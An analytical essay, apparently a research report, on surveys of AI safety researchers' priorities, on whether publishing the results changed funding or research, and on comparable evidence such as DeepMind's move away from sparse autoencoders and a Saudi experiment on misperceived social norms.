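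Differences in how respondents read the question probably don't explain the split over timelines either. They could explain it only if those who expected AGI later were more likely to assume a fixed budget, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

A future survey could avoid the problem by asking respondents how they would divide an extra $100 million among the areas, and which areas they would cut to free up $100 million if there were no new money. It should also tell them roughly how much each area receives now. The answers would be in dollars, so a funder could compare them with an actual budget. They would also show when a respondent would expand an area if there were new money but cut it if there weren't.

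The Summit's question used one scale for "resources", which could mean people as well as money. Attendees broadly agreed in their memos that a shortage of talent, rather than funding, was holding the field back. Someone who believed this might want more experienced researchers to move to an area but see little use in giving it another grant.

### When experts see each other's answers

The Summit dispute was partly about respondents who had read the same arguments before they answered. In a Delphi study, this happens by design. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons. This lets them learn from each other's arguments without being influenced by the reputation of whoever made them.

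*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study was semi-anonymous, since the paper lists many of the panellists as coauthors. Experts mostly rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24.

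The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a respondent could give a high figure without expecting mass deaths. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%.

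When everyone chose three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% included the centralisation of power, making it the second most common choice. This offers some independent support for the Summit's leading priority, because Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel very differently. But their category is much broader than a permanent dictatorship, since it also covers unequal economic benefits.

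Concern about a risk justifies more spending only if the money would help. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable each risk was, but they did ask for a second set of estimates that assumed organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers or states, and from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities. The panel may therefore have considered competition easier to reduce, although not all the experts rated both risks, and each could imagine different measures.

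The main results report how much the panel agreed after three rounds, but not how far answers moved between rounds, so they do not show whether views converged. At the end, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and their top concerns were widely spread. The most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by 26.8%, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

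There was more agreement about who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a clear majority matched it exactly. Of the cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The definition may explain part of the difference. If the median is at the top of the scale, at least half the answers must equal it, whereas a median in the middle can occur even if few people chose it.

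Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could measure how much the spread of answers narrowed from the first round to the last. The comparison should include only the 214 people who finished, because the loss of dissenters could by itself move the average or narrow the spread. The survey form filled in each person's previous answers, which probably made people less likely to change them. If views did converge, the experts' written reasons might help show whether they had found each other's arguments convincing or had only moved towards the majority.

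## Whether publishing the results changed funding or research

Survey organizers usually hope to influence what others fund or study. The best-documented success is one research report prompted by the August 2020 survey. There is little evidence that any of the surveys redirected much funding.

### What would show an effect

A survey can be widely read, linked to and quoted without changing where money, staff or working time go. A funder or researcher may announce a change of plan in response, but that is only a stated intention until the resources move.

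Resources can also move for other reasons. Suppose the respondents to a survey call for more work on monitoring AI agents. Spending on that work grew from $4 million to $5 million in the year before publication and to $6.5 million in the year after. Of the later $1.5 million rise, $1 million continues the earlier trend, which leaves $0.5 million. If growth in a similar area that the survey didn't cover also sped up, from $1 million a year to $1.3 million, the survey can account for at most about $0.2 million.

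A funder's statement that a survey led to a grant would also be useful evidence, but people often cite surveys to support decisions they have already made, so it would help to know what the funder would otherwise have done. The lack of such statements doesn't prove much, because grantmakers rarely publish their full reasons and researchers can change topic without explaining why.

### The report that grew out of the 2020 survey

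Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to help researchers decide which risk scenarios to analyse. They collected answers in August 2020 but published only a shortened version of the results, in June 2021. Anyone who wanted the full version had to ask for it and say what they would use it for.

In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), Clarke describes several difficulties that would have slowed any team. The organisers took a while to find a form of publication that every respondent would accept. They had promised that only the three of them would see the raw answers, so they couldn't get help with the analysis. They also hadn't decided in advance how to draw conclusions from the answers, and they started again after readers told them their first written conclusions were flawed. They had to drop a planned analysis of why people work on AI risk because some respondents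 misunderstood or rejected the categories.

Other people were already doing the kind of work the organisers wanted to encourage when the results came out. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* mentions recent "failure stories" by Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, and a collection of scenarios from AI Impacts. Any later growth in such writing could therefore have continued a trend that began without the survey.

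Scott Alexander wrote about the survey on Astral Codex Ten, and the results page lists eleven forum posts and several comments that link to it, not counting a cross-post, a translation and Clarke's own account. The posts include two organisations' annual reports and an overview of AI governance. None of the titles suggests a grant or a new research programme.

The exception is *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in November 2024. In it, Martin refers to "the survey which motivated this research" and builds his categories on its results. For example, he adds a category for totalitarianism because some respondents described a world that was bad but too stable to change. He also widens the survey's "misuse" scenario into "decay" to cover respondents' worries about fragile infrastructure and failing institutions.

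This is the follow-up that the organisers had recommended, and Martin explains why he did it. But he also reviewed a wide range of other writing on the subject, and he might have produced a similar report without the survey. The report probably took a few months of research time. It came out more than four years after the answers were collected, and in it Martin misdates the survey to 2019.

Martin found respondents' unpublished free-text descriptions of "other scenarios" the most useful part of the survey. Clarke, one of the organisers, similarly wished that they had asked more open questions and fewer that required a probability.

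The Center on Long-Term Risk was also one of the organisations whose researchers received the survey, so people there were more likely than outsiders to know that fuller results existed and whom to ask for them. A funder with no connections to the field would have had only the summary.

### AE Studio's donations and its own agenda

AE Studio has used its survey mainly to support a strategy it already favoured. On its alignment web page, which Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio* copied in March 2026, the company says that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed thought today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. It calls this a crisis and presents its self-funded research on neglected approaches as the response.

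The survey did not necessarily lead to the research, because AE Studio was already interested in neglected approaches when it ran the survey. Finding neglected directions was one of its reasons for asking about respondents' personalities and values. If most respondents had said the field was on track, the company could still have argued that they were overlooking something. Calling the respondents "top" is also generous, since only about 40% had been involved for two years or more.

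The survey may have influenced AE Studio's arguments more than its research. The company said it would follow up in particular on the finding that researchers mostly saw no conflict between alignment and more capable AI. Seven later forum posts link to the results, and one argues for a "negative alignment tax", AE Studio's term for methods that make AI both safer and more capable. None of the posts' titles suggests that an outside funder had changed its plans.

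In the comments on the results, a representative of the training programme MATS said that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms, and asked whether AE Studio had considered sponsoring bounties for such work. The company suggested continuing the conversation privately and said it wanted to support neglected approaches in any way it could, which is at most a statement of intent.

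In the same exchange, AE Studio advised people who hire researchers to give more weight to work ethic and the ability to collaborate. MATS replied that its own interviews about the field's talent needs, which it had not yet published, generally agreed. If employers later changed how they hired, it could be hard to tell whether AE Studio's survey or MATS's interviews had influenced them.

The survey's one certain effect on resources was the $40 that AE Studio donated for each eligible respondent. Respondents to the alignment survey chose where the money went:

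| Organisation | Respondents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 37 | $1,480 |
| MATS | 26 | $1,040 |
| FAR AI | 11 | $440 |
| Center for AI Safety | 8 | $320 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 6 | $240 |
| Catalyze Impact | 5 | $200 |
| All | 93 | $3,720 |

In March 2024, AE Studio announced that this survey and associated ones had raised about $10,000 for "high-impact alignment organizations". The final total was $10,280, but $6,560 of that came from the survey of effective altruists, who gave much of their share to global health and animal welfare.

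These donations resulted from people filling in the form, so they would have been the same if AE Studio had never published the answers. They are still a small piece of evidence about priorities. About two-thirds of the money went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, which both train new researchers. But respondents could choose only from AE Studio's list and may have favoured programmes they had attended.

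### Advice written for funders

The IAPS survey was more clearly designed to influence budgets. O'Brien and colleagues closed it in March 2025 and published a ranked list that May, so funders had recent results. They recommended spending less than $10 million over the first two years on independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and testbeds for interactions between several systems. In the online summary, they also suggested that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation fund the most promising areas directly, or encourage others to do so through tax incentives and official lists of research gaps.

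The summary names no funder that had agreed to use the ranking. An investigator could check whether any did so later by looking for citations of the survey in calls for proposals published since May 2025. A new grant for evaluations would be weak evidence of the survey's influence without a citation, since alignment researchers had already rated evaluations highly in early 2024. A call for work on an area that funders had previously ignored would be much better evidence if it gave the ranking as the reason.

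The ranking's imprecision could help show whether publishing it affected funding. Many areas had only three or four ratings, so which of several similar areas made the top ten was a matter of luck. If areas that just made the top ten later received much more money than areas that just missed it, the ranking would be a plausible cause. Only a few areas were close enough to the cutoff to compare, so this method could detect only a large effect.

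The effect of the 2026 Summit survey would be harder to isolate. Its strongest result was support for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, but widely read memos at the same meeting had also argued for this. If a grantmaker read the memos, asked for more work on human takeover in the survey and then funded some, the memos could explain both her answer and her grant. The published results and the discussion beneath them mention no grant or hire that followed. An investigator would need to compare funders' grants and statements from before February 2026 with later ones, and ask grantmakers when they first became interested in the topic.

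Funding might also be the wrong measure of a survey's effect. Attendees broadly agreed that talent was the field's main constraint, so a successful survey might persuade experienced people to change jobs without changing total funding.

### Press coverage and spending

AI Impacts' surveys have reached a broader audience. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported on the latest one, and other researchers have reused its extinction question. AI Impacts also cites its own survey in a list of evidence for existential risk, saying that the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction at 5–10%.

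These examples show only that the results received attention. A government report that quoted the 5% figure would show that an official had found it useful, but perhaps only to introduce a policy already agreed. Evidence of an effect on spending would have to come from a budget document or an account of how officials reached their decision.

Spending on AI safety has grown over the past decade, and O'Brien and colleagues say that funding for reliability and security research has increased in recent years. But the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. An unchanged estimate is unlikely to explain much of the growth, though each survey may have reached people who had never heard it before. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave funders another reason to take an interest in the subject, and there is no comparison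 group of funders who missed that news.

### A change that followed an experiment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities in 2025 and explained why. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

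They compared their method mainly with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect something in a model's internal activity. They trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used tricks absent from the training data to disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look harmful.

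The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on prompts similar to those in training, but clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues said they would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They did not think their own experiment was enough to justify this, but other teams had found similar problems when using the method for other tasks. One critic objected that the experiment showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders. Smith's team did not abandon the method, and later released a new set of autoencoders for other researchers.

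The change had gone further by the end of the year, when the Google DeepMind team said in a summary of its new approach that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving more immediate safety problems. It urged other researchers to do the same. The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own, and thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour of the newest models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites a case at Anthropic in which a simple method worked better than complex ones.

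This is better evidence of a cause than exists for any of the surveys, because the people who made the decision described what had changed their minds. They could also act on the evidence more easily, because they had run the experiment, understood its weaknesses and controlled their own working time. A survey organiser has to convince a funder or researcher that the respondents are right, and that person must also be free to act.

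Smith and colleagues also speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. Anonymous surveys are supposed to reveal this kind of doubt about one's own programme, but these eight researchers published it under their own names. AE Studio's respondents had rated interpretability as one of the most promising areas a year earlier, though the category was too broad to show what they thought of sparse autoencoders.

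An analyst would need to know how many people worked on each agenda each year to tell whether the rest of the field followed. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, lists the papers, funders and sometimes the approximate number of staff for each agenda. AE Studio took its list of agendas from an earlier edition, so its ratings could in principle be compared with later staffing. But the staff estimates are very rough. The estimate for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models is 10 to 50 people, so the number could triple from 15 to 45 and still be within that range.

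### An experiment on what people think of their neighbours' views

Another field has much better evidence that telling people what others privately think can change what they do. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied attitudes to women working outside the home in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives took a job.

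Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid participants for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

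A random half of the men learned the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and a service that would help his wife look for work. Choosing the service meant giving up the gift card, so the choice was more than an expression of opinion. Of the men who learned the number, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who didn't.

The information raised the sign-up rate only among men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, from 21% to about 33%. The rate for the other men was already 31% and did not change. The researchers would expect this if the men had been worried about their neighbours' disapproval and the true figure reassured them.

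Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened. They also worked with a survey company offering about 300 women a one-day job, either making calls from home or interviewing people in shopping centres for 20% more pay. Before the women chose, a randomly chosen group of them learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

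| Outcome | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Men who chose the job service over a gift card | 23% | 32% |
| Wives who had applied for a job outside the home 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wives who had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Women who chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Women who turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The last row comes from the company's records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The figures for applications and interviews come from the husbands' reports. The experiment was too small to show whether more of the wives ended up with jobs outside the home, although the difference was in the expected direction.

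Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether the men had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the national survey, half of the respondents received a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, which hid their opinion of any single statement. By comparing lists with and without the statement about women's work, the researchers estimated that 80% agreed with it, close to the 82% who said so directly.

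*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's employment. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. People can therefore misjudge their group's views on one question without making the same mistake on a closely related one.

### What carries over to researchers

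The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed correctly predicted which research agendas their colleagues found promising, so publishing the ranking didn't correct a misperception. If the Saudi results are a guide, publishing it probably had little effect on which agendas researchers chose.

Publishing the results is more likely to change research on subjects where respondents seemed to be wrong about their colleagues' views, such as whether alignment should be more multidisciplinary. A researcher might want to work with psychologists but expect her colleagues to think it a waste of time. Learning that more than 55% of them favoured a more multidisciplinary field could encourage her to propose the project.

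She would still need a psychologist, a grant and perhaps her employer's permission. In the Saudi recruitment experiment, the job already existed, paid more than the alternative and required no new skills, and the women had shown interest in similar work from home. Worry about other people's opinions may have been the only obstacle left for some of them. A researcher who has spent five years on interpretability might need a year or more to become useful in another field, and she may have a mortgage and a visa that depend on her current job.

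The size of the Saudi effect is therefore a poor guide to how strongly AI safety researchers would respond, but the experiment suggests where to look for an effect. Doctoral students, applicants to training programmes and people between jobs can change direction more easily than established researchers. A survey might also have more effect if a funder offered grants for the neglected work at the same time. Grantmakers can act more directly, although many have to persuade a committee or a donor.

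Publishing the results could also discourage people. If only 10% of respondents think an agenda is promising, a student who was about to join it may give up, even if the 10% are right. Supporters could also become quieter once they learn that they are a small minority, whereas the Saudi experiment corrected a belief that was holding back a large majority.

### A test with applicants and grantmakers

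A survey organiser could run a randomised trial to test whether seeing the results changes what people choose to work on. A training programme would first ask its applicants to predict some of the results, such as the share of researchers who want more multidisciplinary work. A random half would then see the actual figures, while the rest would read something of similar length on another subject. Afterwards, all the applicants would choose the kind of project they wanted to work on.

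The organiser should run the trial before publishing the survey, because the comparison group could read the results online afterwards. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had ten months between collecting the answers and publishing them, which would have been long enough. They could also have avoided one of the problems Clarke regretted by registering in advance which choices they would compare and how.

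MATS gets enough applicants to make a trial feasible. Commenting on AE Studio's results, a MATS representative mentioned 719 applicants to two MATS programmes who had shared their gender, so the total was at least 719. With that many people, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 29% in the share who chose multidisciplinary projects.

Applicants' choices on a form show only what they say they intend to do, so the organiser should find out what they are working on a year later. Many will have left the field or stopped replying. If 300 could still be reached, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 14 percentage points or more. The organiser should also check that similar numbers had dropped out of each half, because the information itself might persuade some people to leave.

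There are too few grantmakers for the same design, but each reads many proposals. A funder could attach a short briefing to every proposal and include the survey's results in a random half of the briefings. If grantmakers score proposals from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of two points, the trial would need about 250 scores in each half to detect a half-point difference. A dozen grantmakers who each read 42 proposals would provide roughly enough scores, or somewhat too few if several of them scored the same proposals.

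The funder could then compare how much money the two sets of proposals received. If the survey results raised the scores of proposals in highly rated areas but the same projects got funded, the survey would have changed grantmakers' opinions without changing how they allocated money.
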